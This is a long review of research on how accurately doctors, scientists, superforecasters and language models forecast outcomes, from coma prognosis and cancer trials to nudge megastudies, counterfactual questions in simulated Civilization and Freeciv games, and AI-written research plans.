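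Waiting longer does not make a decision to withdraw life support reliable if the evidence stays weak. Lagebrant and colleagues found that 71% of patients whose life support ended before the median time of 143 hours had at least two signs of a poor outcome, compared with 54% of those whose support ended later. Recovery was also more common among patients matched to the later group (23% to 30%) than among those matched to the earlier group (10% to 15%). Some doctors may have waited because the tests were inconclusive, then withdrawn support even though the results still did not clearly point to a poor outcome.

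Requiring two signs works best when the tests fail for different reasons. Sedatives can suppress both the EEG and the eye reflexes, so both tests may be wrong at once. The one German patient who recovered after two bad signs had this pair. The patient's evoked potentials were present, and the NSE level was below the study's threshold.

The rule also leaves many patients without a clear forecast. In Germany, fewer than a quarter of the patients with poor outcomes had two or more bad signs by day 14. According to *The neurological phoenix*, a 2026 review, the latest European guideline includes a formal "indeterminate" category for patients who need longer observation. The matched comparison suggests that continued treatment matters most for these patients.

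Another safeguard is to separate the forecast from the decision. Resuscitation Council UK advises discussing prognosis separately from withdrawing support, and says the decision to withdraw should also take account of the patient's wishes and other illnesses. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for the TEMP-CARE trial, goes further. It assigns the forecast to an outside doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received and gives no advice on withdrawal. Until that forecast is made, the patient's own doctors may not withdraw support on the presumption of a poor outcome. This prevents some early withdrawals, but the forecast can still influence what happens afterwards.

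The American Heart Association acknowledges that self-fulfilling predictions have biased many of the studies behind such guidelines. It also reports that life support is still often withdrawn early.

### Forecasts that doctors can check

Doctors' forecasts of death look more accurate when the outcome can be observed. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, Stone, Chu and colleagues (2022) analysed PiPS2, which followed 1,833 patients with incurable cancer in England and Wales. Shortly after each patient joined, a doctor and a nurse separately estimated the patient's chance of surviving for 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 and 60 days. Most of these patients did not depend on a decision about life support, so a pessimistic forecast was much less likely to cause the patient's death.

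The table compares the doctors' average forecasts with what happened. The last column gives the Brier score of someone who knew the overall survival rate and stated it for every patient.

| Days | Doctors' average forecast of survival | Patients who survived | Doctors' Brier score | Score from the overall rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 90.6% | 94.1% | 0.036 | 0.056 |
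| 7 | 83.2% | 86.3% | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| 15 | 73.1% | 75.0% | 0.129 | 0.188 |
| 30 | 58.2% | 60.3% | 0.169 | 0.239 |
| 60 | 43.1% | 43.2% | 0.183 | 0.245 |

The averages are all within 3.5 percentage points of the true rates. Stone and colleagues call them remarkably accurate, but warn that they may only illustrate the "wisdom of crowds" and reveal little about the value of a forecast for one patient. Hundreds of doctors contributed, and the optimists' errors could have cancelled out the pessimists'.

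The doctors could also tell patients apart to some extent. Their Brier scores were between 25% and 41% better, depending on the time point, than the scores from giving every patient the overall rate, and patients they gave lower chances of survival died sooner. Predicting individual deaths was still difficult. When doctors said that a patient would die within a week, they were right 77% of the time (94 of 122), but they identified only 37% of the 251 patients who died that soon.

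The form of the question also mattered. When the doctor and nurse had to agree on whether a patient would live for "days", "weeks" or "months", they were right 62% of the time. Their errors were mostly optimistic, with 503 forecasts too long and 194 too short, whereas the doctors' average probabilities were slightly pessimistic. Forecasters who must choose one category cannot express doubt, so they would naturally put a patient with a 60% chance of living for two months in "months", even though such patients often die earlier.

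PiPS2 does not prove that feedback made these doctors accurate, because death from advanced cancer may be easier to predict than recovery from a coma. The doctors were also forecasting survival under existing care, whereas oncologists who predict trial results are forecasting the effect of a treatment.

Doctors' estimates can be accurate on average and still differ widely from one doctor to another. In a survey on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues (2009, *Results from the national sepsis practice survey*) sent American intensive care specialists descriptions of invented patients with septic shock. The patients had the same severity-of-illness score but differed in age, weight and whether they had early lung cancer. Even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the doctors' estimates of the chance of dying in hospital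 ranged from 17% to 78%.

Differences between the patients explained little of this variation. For the healthiest version, a 50-year-old of normal weight without cancer, the estimates ranged from 10% to 69%. Being 70 instead of 50 added only about 8 percentage points to the average estimate, lung cancer 6 and obesity 4. None of the doctors' characteristics that O'Brien and colleagues measured, such as age and experience, predicted who would be pessimistic about survival.

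Pessimistic doctors were also more willing to limit treatment. Each additional 10 percentage points of predicted mortality went with 29% higher odds of recommending a limit. At that rate, a doctor who put the risk at 78% would have nearly five times the odds of recommending one as a doctor who put it at 17%. Only 9% of answers recommended a limit, and most of those were only for an order not to attempt resuscitation if the heart stopped. Only 41% of the doctors replied, and they might act differently with a real patient and family. But if they act as they answered, optimistic doctors will discover many of their mistakes when patients die despite full treatment, while pessimistic doctors will discover fewer, because limiting treatment makes patients less likely to survive and show that the prediction was wrong.

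## Experts forecasting the results of randomized trials

A randomized trial is the most direct way to find out what an action would do, because it tries both options on groups that are alike on average. The result doesn't depend on what experts expect. An oncologist who expects a drug to fail does not make it fail, whereas a doctor's pessimism about a patient can lead to the withdrawal of life support, after which nobody can check whether the doctor was right. Researchers can therefore collect forecasts while a trial is running and score all of them, even the most pessimistic, when the result comes out.

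Trials are a demanding test of forecasters, however, because they leave out the easy cases. In The ASCO Post's *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman explains the principle of clinical equipoise, under which researchers should run a randomized trial only if the expert community is uncertain which treatment is better. Committees of experts also review earlier evidence and decide which trials to launch. The treatments they turn down have no trial results, so these data have selective labels too. Experts who cannot rank the trials that go ahead may still have been good at rejecting worse ones.

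Chance also limits how accurate forecasters can be. In most studies, forecasters predict whether a trial will be "positive", meaning that it finds a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. Researchers often design a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a certain size. Even a forecaster who knew the treatment had an effect of that size could do no better than forecast 80%, for an expected Brier score of 0.16.

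### Oncologists and cancer trials

Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, collected forecasts from 137 specialists in genitourinary, lung or colorectal cancer. Each specialist estimated the chance that each of five ongoing trials in their specialty would be positive. Their mean forecast was 34%, close to the 40% of trials that were positive. But their average Brier score was 0.29, better than the 0.33 expected from random forecasts and worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. They could hardly tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones (AUC 0.52).

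Suppose an oncologist forecasts 15 trials, giving 5 of them a 64% chance and the other 10 a 19% chance. The mean forecast is 34%. Now suppose that 2 of the 5 favoured trials and 4 of the other 10 are positive, which is 40% of each group. The oncologist's AUC is exactly 0.5. When forecasts are unrelated to outcomes, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)² + v,

where p is the share of trials that are positive, f is the mean forecast and v is the variance of the forecasts. Here that gives 0.24 + 0.004 + 0.045, or 0.29, the same as the real oncologists' score. The middle term is tiny because the oncologist was nearly right about the overall rate. The last term is the penalty for treating some trials as more promising than others when the distinction has nothing to do with the results. Saying 34% every time would have removed that penalty and scored 0.24.

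An algorithm trained on base rates scored 0.19. It must have given different rates to different trials, and those differences must have matched the results fairly well, because using a single rate for every trial would have scored at least 0.24 when 40% of trials were positive. Success rates vary by disease. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* reports that 54% of breast cancer trials met their main goal, compared with 41% of lung and gastrointestinal trials.

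Pooling the oncologists' forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but did not improve discrimination (AUC 0.43). Averaging moved extreme forecasts closer to the middle, which reduced the penalty for unjustified distinctions.

The study's main weakness is its small number of trials. It covered about 15, five in each of three specialties, and six were positive. With so few trials, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so the true AUC of the pooled forecasts could have been 0.7. Kimmelman, who worked on the study, also says that better incentives for accuracy might have changed the results.

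### Training with feedback

Bail judges and doctors rarely learn what would have happened in the cases they refused, so it would be useful to know whether feedback makes experts more accurate. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) tested this by randomizing 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to a short training module or to no training. In the training, experts forecast the results of five recently completed trials and then learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then made a total of 1,217 forecasts for 25 ongoing trials.

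The training made no detectable difference. The mean Brier score was 0.21 with feedback and 0.22 without it, and the AUCs were 0.73 and 0.70. A forecaster can't learn much from five results. If 40% of trials are positive, about a third of sets of five will include at most one positive trial, and about another third will include three or more. A well-calibrated expert could easily conclude from such a set that they were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The control group was also already well calibrated, so feedback had little to correct.

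More surprisingly, both groups did significantly better than always saying 50%, and they could tell positive trials from the others fairly well. The two studies covered different cancers, and each included so few trials that luck could explain much of the difference between their results. Together they suggest that oncologists can have a modest ability to pick out successful trials, though it may not appear in every specialty.

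### Investigators forecasting their own trials

The person running a trial knows its plan best but also has a stake in the outcome. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials in many areas of medicine. The 740 who replied estimated how likely their trial was to do each of three things: have a positive result, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish on time.

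| Outcome | Mean forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result (104 trials) | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Finished on time (536 trials) | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three and were worst at predicting how their own plans would run. For recruitment, 158 of the 281 put the chance of success at 90% or more, but only 120 trials succeeded. Even if all 120 had belonged to those 158 investigators, the group's success rate would have been only 76%.

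The investigators' forecasts of the scientific result were no more accurate than always saying 50%, but their AUC of 0.76 means that a funder could have lowered every forecast and still ranked the trials fairly well by the investigators' optimism. The task was probably easier than the oncologists' in one respect, because the sample mixed early and late trials of drugs, devices and behavioural programmes, about a fifth of them without randomization. The study was limited by a low response rate and by the decision to stop collecting data once about 100 results were available, which favoured trials that reported quickly.

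Clinicians are also optimistic about individual patients. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, Pontén, Flygare and colleagues (2024) studied a Swedish trial of online therapy for adolescents who self-injured. Clinicians assessed each patient in person and predicted whether the self-injury would have stopped by a month after treatment. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 67% for a statistical model and 49% for the assumption that everyone would stop. The clinicians also predicted that 98% of the patients would improve overall, so the researchers could not study whether clinicians could tell which patients would not improve.

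### A key-pressing task and the value of averaging

Psychologists and economists can test forecasts more easily than oncologists can, because their experiments are short and can compare many treatments at once. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked experts and nonexperts to forecast the effects of 15 incentives on people doing a dull task. The workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. Some earned money for themselves, some earned it for charity, and others received only encouragement, such as a comparison with their peers.

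The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. This follows partly from arithmetic. For any set of forecasts of the same quantity,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

If an incentive adds 10 points and two experts forecast 4 and 20, their squared errors are 36 and 100, an average of 68. Their average forecast is 12, which has a squared error of only 4. The difference, 64, is the variance of their forecasts. Averaging therefore removes the part of the error that comes from disagreement and leaves the part that the experts share.

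Experts forecast the scores more accurately than nonexperts but ranked the incentives no better, and the ranking is what someone choosing an incentive would need. Experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments were unrelated to their accuracy.

Much of what the experts got right required little psychology. Before forecasting, they saw the scores of participants who earned nothing, 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, estimated the other scores by drawing straight lines between those three results, assuming that only the size of the payment mattered. These estimates were at least as accurate as the typical economist's forecasts. The economists tended to exaggerate psychological effects. They expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points out of about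 2,000, but it lowered them by 25.

### Gym visits, flu vaccines and nudges

The same exaggeration appears in larger experiments on real behaviour. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioral science* (2021), Milkman, Gromet and colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to one of 54 four-week programmes designed by 30 scientists. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one gave members a small reward for returning after a missed workout. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

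They also greatly overestimated the gains. Collins, in *What we learn when we test everything*, converts the significant gains into 0.14 to 0.40 extra visits a week, on top of an average of 1.48. Bowen reports that 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies expected an average gain of 2.5 visits a week, which would have more than doubled attendance. The actual average gain was about one visit every six weeks. The table gives Bowen's comparisons for this and three other sets of forecasts.

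| Forecasters | Quantity forecast | Mean forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 practitioners | Extra gym visits per week | 2.5 | about 0.17 |
| 24 professors and graduate students | Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people, after text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 237 behavioural scientists | Effect of a government "nudge" on the target behaviour, in percentage points | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 76 psychologists | Chance that a published finding replicates | 54% | 32% |

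In the first three studies, someone who predicted no effect would have been significantly more accurate than the average forecaster. This is a low standard, since forecasting zero for every programme gives no basis for choosing between them. But the forecasters' failure to meet it shows how misleading their forecasts would have been to anyone deciding whether a programme was worth its cost.

Averaging the forecasts would have helped much more in the flu study than in the gym study, because the errors had different sources. In the flu study, the forecasters' shared optimism accounted for only about 9% of their squared error, and most of the rest was scatter that averaging would have removed. Shared optimism accounted for about 90% of the error in the gym study, so averaging would have helped very little.

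Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behaviour, such as work schedules, mood and the weather. Experience with such experiments seemed to reduce the optimism about nudges, but the differences between experience groups were not statistically significant. Forecasters who had run more than five trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points.

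The judges' failure to rank the gym programmes is weaker evidence. Collins, in *Megastudy scepticism*, points out that each programme had only about 1,000 participants, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.32 visits a week or more. The largest effect was 0.40. Most of the true differences between programmes must have been too small to measure well, so even a perfect forecaster would have matched the observed ranking poorly. This objection does not affect the finding that the judges overestimated the average effect, because that average was measured across the whole sample.

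Forecasts had already influenced which treatments the flu study tested. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) reports that scientists submitted more than 30 designs and the organisers chose nine, partly by forecasting their impact. All 22 messages in those nine designs increased vaccination, but nobody knows whether the rejected designs would have done worse.

### One hundred projects and the problem of confidence

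A single experiment can give a misleading picture of how well people forecast. The broadest evidence comes from a website where researchers post studies for others to forecast before the results are out. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects posted there between 2020 and 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. Results were available for 66 of the projects.

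Forecasters again overestimated effects, but their average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. A policymaker could therefore use the forecasts by adjusting them all downward, much as a funder could with the investigators' forecasts.

Expertise in the field of the study did not improve accuracy, although academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Past performance was a more useful guide, since people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well. DellaVigna and Vivalt identified a group of "superforecasters", a term from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Practice alone didn't explain their accuracy, because repeat forecasters in general were not more accurate, although a panel of motivated ones was.

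Forecasters' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. More confident forecasters had been somewhat more accurate in the key-pressing experiment, but they were less accurate across the website's projects. The second finding deserves more weight because it covers many kinds of study. It is a reason for caution about any system that relies on reviewers to say when they are unsure.

### Language models as forecasters

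Researchers have begun to give the same task to large language models. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The differences between its simulated groups had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, however, so forecasts three times too large would have scored just as well.

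*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) raises a different objection, that simulated answers can resemble human answers without changing in the right way when the treatment changes. The way to settle this is to compare forecasts with measured effects that the model could not have seen.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI models forecast 1,459 effects from 36 papers, nearly all of which reported randomized experiments. The models read the plan that researchers had registered before each study and had no internet access. For each model, Vivalt used only papers whose results first appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff.

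The most recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points. Many of the effects were small, so even a crude forecast would often have been close. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that average and 0.040 for always predicting zero. The models therefore did better than the "no effect" forecast, whereas the behavioural scientists had done worse than it, although on different experiments.

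Their forecasts were also close to the right size. Among Astra's forecasts, an increase of 1 in the predicted effect went with an average increase of 0.86 in the reported effect. The nudge forecasters expected effects about three times too large.

The models' stated uncertainty was informative, unlike the confidence of human forecasters on the website. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. For the oldest, GPT-5.1, it did so 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors.

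A model might already have been exposed to some results through a conference talk or an early draft. When Vivalt gave the models papers with earlier public disclosures, they recognised some results, but they reported recognising none in the papers used for the analysis. The models' forecasts were still more accurate than using the average of the other papers as the forecast, even after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the model had forecast best. Leaked results are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

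Selection is harder to rule out, because Vivalt started with 14,103 possible questions and most had no matching number in the published paper. The registered plans were also unusually detailed, and longer plans tended to go with better forecasts. The models may do worse on a brief proposal, or on effects that researchers planned to measure and then left out of the paper. No people forecast the same effects, so the study can't be used to tell whether the models were better than experts.

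Medical trials have been harder for language models. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,462 questions about 554 drug trials, such as whether a treatment would significantly outperform a placebo. An automated search excluded trials with any results online before a cutoff date. The researchers checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand and found only one possible leak, a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn. Simple statistical models trained on past trials did about as well as the language models and sometimes better. Letting the language models look up similar completed trials brought small, inconsistent gains. The paper was published in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was available, so its results do not cover the newest models.

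## Forecasting interventions in simulated worlds

A randomized trial needs many similar cases, so it can show what a drug does but not what would have happened if the United States had not invaded Iraq. Researchers have tested political forecasts mainly in tournaments, where people give probabilities for events and receive a score once the outcome is known. But if a government rejects a policy, nobody can observe what it would have done, so nobody can score a forecast of its effects.

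### What forecasting tournaments established

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of geopolitical forecasting, collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), by Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, reports that the experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform even simple statistical models. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that when experts were 85% confident of an event, it happened roughly 65% to 70% of the time.

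In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament between five research programmes. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It randomly assigned forecasters to different working conditions, so it could estimate what helped. Training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or prediction markets instead of alone. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly another 10% of the project's advantage over other programmes. The project also put its top 2% of forecasters, the original "superforecasters", into elite teams. They did just as well the following year, which suggests that their first results were not just luck.

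The largest gain, 35%, came from better ways of combining forecasts. Five advisers might each give an event a 70% chance. If they have all read the same report, 70% is still the best estimate. If the odds were initially even and each adviser has independent evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 99%. The project's formula raised 70% to roughly 85%, a compromise that usually worked but sometimes failed badly.

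Even the best forecasters could not predict very far ahead. According to *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were 80 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier tournaments, hardly anyone did much better than chance on questions about five years ahead.

### Inventing the control group

In the early 1990s, Tetlock asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say yes and liberals no. Their answers matched their politics so closely that the question could have been part of a test of ideology. Both sides agreed that Reagan had nearly died in the 1981 assassination attempt, so they could agree on how easily history might have changed, but they disagreed about what would have followed. Tetlock compares this to an experiment in which the researcher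 can always invent the control group's data.

Thinking harder about alternatives does not necessarily help. People who were asked to imagine ways the Cuban missile crisis could have turned violent gave the various endings probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Tetlock says people make the same mistake when they imagine many possible futures.

A good record on real events might be a reason to trust someone's counterfactual judgments. Tetlock imagines forecasters who, before the Iraq war, predicted what would happen with and without an invasion. Some correctly foresee the sectarian conflict that followed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that success on one question predicts success on another only if both require the same knowledge. That seems right, but we can't check it against history because we never see what would have happened without the invasion.

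### Correct forecasts that mislead a decision-maker

Even a well-calibrated forecast of P(Y | X) can mislead someone deciding whether to do X. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y in cases where X happens. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, whether or not it would have happened otherwise. The two differ when whatever leads people to choose X also affects Y.

Suppose a strategy game has 100 cities, half of them next to a hostile neighbour. Rulers usually build walls where they expect an attack.

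| | Cities | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbour, walls | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Hostile neighbour, no walls | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Peaceful neighbour, walls | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Peaceful neighbour, no walls | 40 | 8 (20%) |

Enemies capture 21 of the 50 walled cities (42%) and 16 of the 50 unwalled ones (32%), but walls do protect cities, assuming that the neighbour is the only relevant difference between the two groups. If every city had walls, enemies would capture 30 cities: half of the 50 threatened ones and a tenth of the others. If no city had walls, they would capture 50. A forecaster who gives walled cities a 42% chance of capture is perfectly calibrated, yet a ruler who compares that figure with the 32% for unwalled cities will decide against walls.

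Prediction markets can mislead in the same way. In a conditional market, traders bet on whether enemies will capture a city if its ruler builds walls, and the market cancels all the bets if the ruler doesn't build them. If the ruler has scouts' reports that the traders haven't seen, a decision to build suggests that an attack is coming, so the traders are right to raise the price. The ruler could avoid this by publishing, before trading starts, everything the decision will depend on, because traders would then learn nothing new from the decision.

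Another problem with letting the market make the decision is that traders may profit from hiding what they know. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that this can happen if the rule is always to take the action with the best forecast. Suppose the market gives action A a 70% chance of success and action B a 50% chance, but one trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 75%. Under a scoring rule based on squared error, the expected reward for correcting a forecast from q to the true value p is (p − q)². If the trader honestly corrects both forecasts, the market selects A and the trader can expect a reward of 0.10², or 0.01. If the trader corrects only B, the market selects B, the worse action, and the expected reward rises to 0.25², or about 0.06.

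The solution is to choose at random, giving every action some chance of selection, and to pay more for forecasts about actions that were unlikely to be selected. Random choice also makes P(Y | X) equal to P(Y | do(X)), because the choice is no longer evidence about the circumstances. But the decision-maker must then sometimes carry out an action that looks bad, which may be acceptable for advertisements but not for plans that could be catastrophic.

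A forecast of the wrong quantity is sometimes good enough. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) points out that someone choosing whom to target with an intervention only needs to rank people correctly. Marketing often has the largest effect on customers who already spend the most, so a shop can do well by forecasting spending, which is easier to predict than the effect of an advertisement. In the ruler's case, the forecast was not good enough, because it ranked walls and no walls in the wrong order.

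### FOCUS and the dried-up river

IARPA created the FOCUS programme to find better ways of answering "what if" questions about the past. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that little research had examined how accurate such answers are. Instead of real history, the programme used computer simulations, which researchers can rerun with one thing changed.

Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes a question based on Civilization V, an empire-building game, with the computer playing every side. Forecasters received a 57-page report on one game that ended with the Inca as the strongest power, and had to predict what would have happened if the river around the Inca capital had dried up at the start. The researchers ran the game repeatedly with and without the change to measure its average effect. In another simulation,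 of a pandemic on a fictional island, forecasters had to predict the effect of closing schools early.

Four teams took part in the first round. Good Judgment entered 30 superforecasters, who answered 100 questions over a year. The research firm Raytheon BBN recruited members of the public who had passed tests of intelligence and personality, and had them alternate between working alone and working in groups. Another firm, Charles River Analytics, entered the third team. The fourth was a control group of students training to become intelligence analysts.

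The superforecasters scored 0.6 standard deviations above the control group, Raytheon's volunteers scored 0.37 above it, and the Charles River team scored about the same as it. The superforecasters' success suggests that skill at forecasting real events carries over to simulated interventions, even for people who had never played the game. But these scores only compare the teams with one another, so they don't show whether any team did better than a simple base rate. The superforecasters could simulate 50 games of their own with six civilizations each, which gave them 300 examples of how civilizations usually fare to use as a base rate.

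The pandemic was the hardest simulation to predict. Epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters also made their own forecasts, which the psychologist Barbara Mellers told Quartz were "way off". The remark came without figures, so it is weak evidence about experts in general.

Few published results from FOCUS are available. IARPA says the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but gives no figures. In *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) describe a five-stage method of analysis that they adapted to five sets of FOCUS questions.

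Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, tested ways of combining forecasts from Raytheon's teams of three. Including each member's first forecast as well as the final one reduced the error score by 0.0066. Giving more weight to members their teammates were confident in increased the error score by 0.0034. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the original game also made the forecasts slightly worse, which is weak evidence that accuracy about what happened doesn't guarantee accuracy about what would have happened. These differences are all tiny, and each team answered only 18 questions.

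### Copying a game and changing one thing

Ezra Karger, an economist on the superforecasters' FOCUS team, later helped build a similar test for AI models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series. After computer players reach turn 60, the researchers save the game and write a report of about 300 lines with six maps. The forecaster reads the report and answers questions about later turns, up to turn 270. The researchers then continue the game and score the answers. To test an intervention, they copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and continue it separately, which gives them the outcome of an action that never took place in the original game.

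The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about quantities, such as how many cities a civilization will have. They come from only 11 simulated worlds, so one unexpected war can make many forecasts wrong at once.

Lee and colleagues report detailed results for nine models forecasting the unchanged games, without interventions. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 (GPT-5.1) to 0.313 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The average was 0.205 for questions about 30 turns ahead but rose to 0.287 at 150 turns, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The models had no trouble answering questions about the report itself, so the errors came from forecasting. In one analysis, a model also underestimated financial setbacks. At the longest horizons, about half of the treasuries ended below the model's 10th-percentile forecast.

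Lee and colleagues tested two interventions, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. The gold was a large amount, since the leading civilization in one of the worlds had only 261 at turn 60. For each intervention, they compared a model's original forecast with the one it made when told about the change, and checked which was closer to the outcome in the changed game. Knowing about the change improved the forecasts of all nine models, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

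The models might have been reacting to the "if" in the question and not to the intervention. To check, the researchers gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, a placebo "if" statement that changed nothing. Its Brier score was 0.165 with the placebo and 0.169 without it, so the wording made little difference. But with the real switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360. The model clearly responded to the content of the intervention, but its forecasts were much worse than always saying 50%.

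This poor score may be compatible with the other models' gains. Suppose a model gives a civilization an 80% chance of keeping its capital. If the civilization keeps it in the original game, the squared error is 0.04. If the civilization loses it in the changed game, the same forecast has an error of 0.64, while a forecast revised to 60% has an error of 0.36. Learning about the change has helped the model, but its score is still far worse than in the original game. Alternatively, Claude Opus 4.5 may have misjudged what a republic does.

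The scoring also tests forecasts of what happens after the change, not of how much difference the change makes. A forecaster who knows that large civilizations usually keep growing could therefore score well without knowing anything about republics. The scoring compares each forecast with only one continuation of the game, which depends partly on chance. Lee and colleagues suggest continuing the same game many times and comparing forecasts with how often the event occurs, which would remove most of that noise.

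### Ten people and two worlds

Lee and colleagues also gave 24 of the questions about quantities to ten members of the public, who divided 100% between five ranges of possible answers to each question. The forecasts were scored with a version of the Brier score for quantities, where lower is better. On a question about the number of cities, a score of 0.15 is as bad as naming a single number that is wrong by six.

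The participants scored 0.171 on average, and averaging their forecasts improved the score to 0.154. Someone who had not read the report could have scored slightly better, 0.152, by spreading the probability evenly over the five ranges.

That result is little evidence of how well people can forecast interventions, because all the questions were about unchanged games. It also covers only two worlds, so one surprising game could have determined the result. The participants had a demanding task, whereas the FOCUS superforecasters had practice games, teammates and a record of accurate forecasting. The pilot shows that people can complete the task, and perhaps that untrained people find it hard.

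The pilot also doesn't show whether AI models are now better than top human forecasters. The models answered a much larger set of questions than the people did, and no team of superforecasters took part. While FOCUS was under way, before today's language models, Tetlock said in the *Fireside Chat* that algorithms struggled with the kind of geopolitical question IARPA asked and that people did better. The models in ForecastBench-Sim are older than GPT-6 Astra, which forecast treatment effects well in Vivalt's study. A fair comparison would give current models and superforecasters the same reports and the same interventions.

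### How well a game stands in for the world

Freeciv's rules are fixed and its computer players follow programmed strategies, whereas a real government or company may respond to an intervention in a way nobody has tried before. Forecasters can learn how a republic works in Freeciv by studying the rules, but a real change of government has no such rules to study.

Familiar names can also mislead forecasters. *Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes a US defence research project in which social scientists tried to work out the hidden causes in four simulated societies. The labels on the data often led them to assume causes that the simulation did not contain. Someone who knows a lot about real republics may make the same mistake in Freeciv, and their results there would then understate their skill at forecasting real politics.

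Some evidence suggests that the game measures a more general ability. Models that did better in ForecastBench-Sim also tended to do better on ForecastBench, a benchmark of real-world questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.63 for game questions 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 at 150 turns. Much of this relationship may exist because more capable models do better on most tests, since game scores had a similar correlation (0.48) with a general index of AI capability. All of these figures come from forecasts about games without interventions, so they don't show that a model that predicts interventions well in Freeciv would do so elsewhere.

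The superforecasters' results in FOCUS suggest that skill at forecasting real events carries over to simulated ones. IARPA hoped that practising on simulations would, in turn, make analysts better at judging real decisions. Tetlock called this a "leap of faith", and it is hard to test because nobody can replay the real decisions to see whether the analysts were right.

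## People judging plans written by AI before they are carried out

Researchers can carry out an AI system's plan even if its reviewers expected it to fail, whereas nobody can rerun a real government decision. They have compared reviewers' judgments with results for research proposals and for the lists of steps that AI agents write before acting for a user.

### Research ideas before and after 100 hours of work

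Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas in natural language processing. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce social bias or factual errors. The researchers chose their preferred topics and then each received a random idea, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper.

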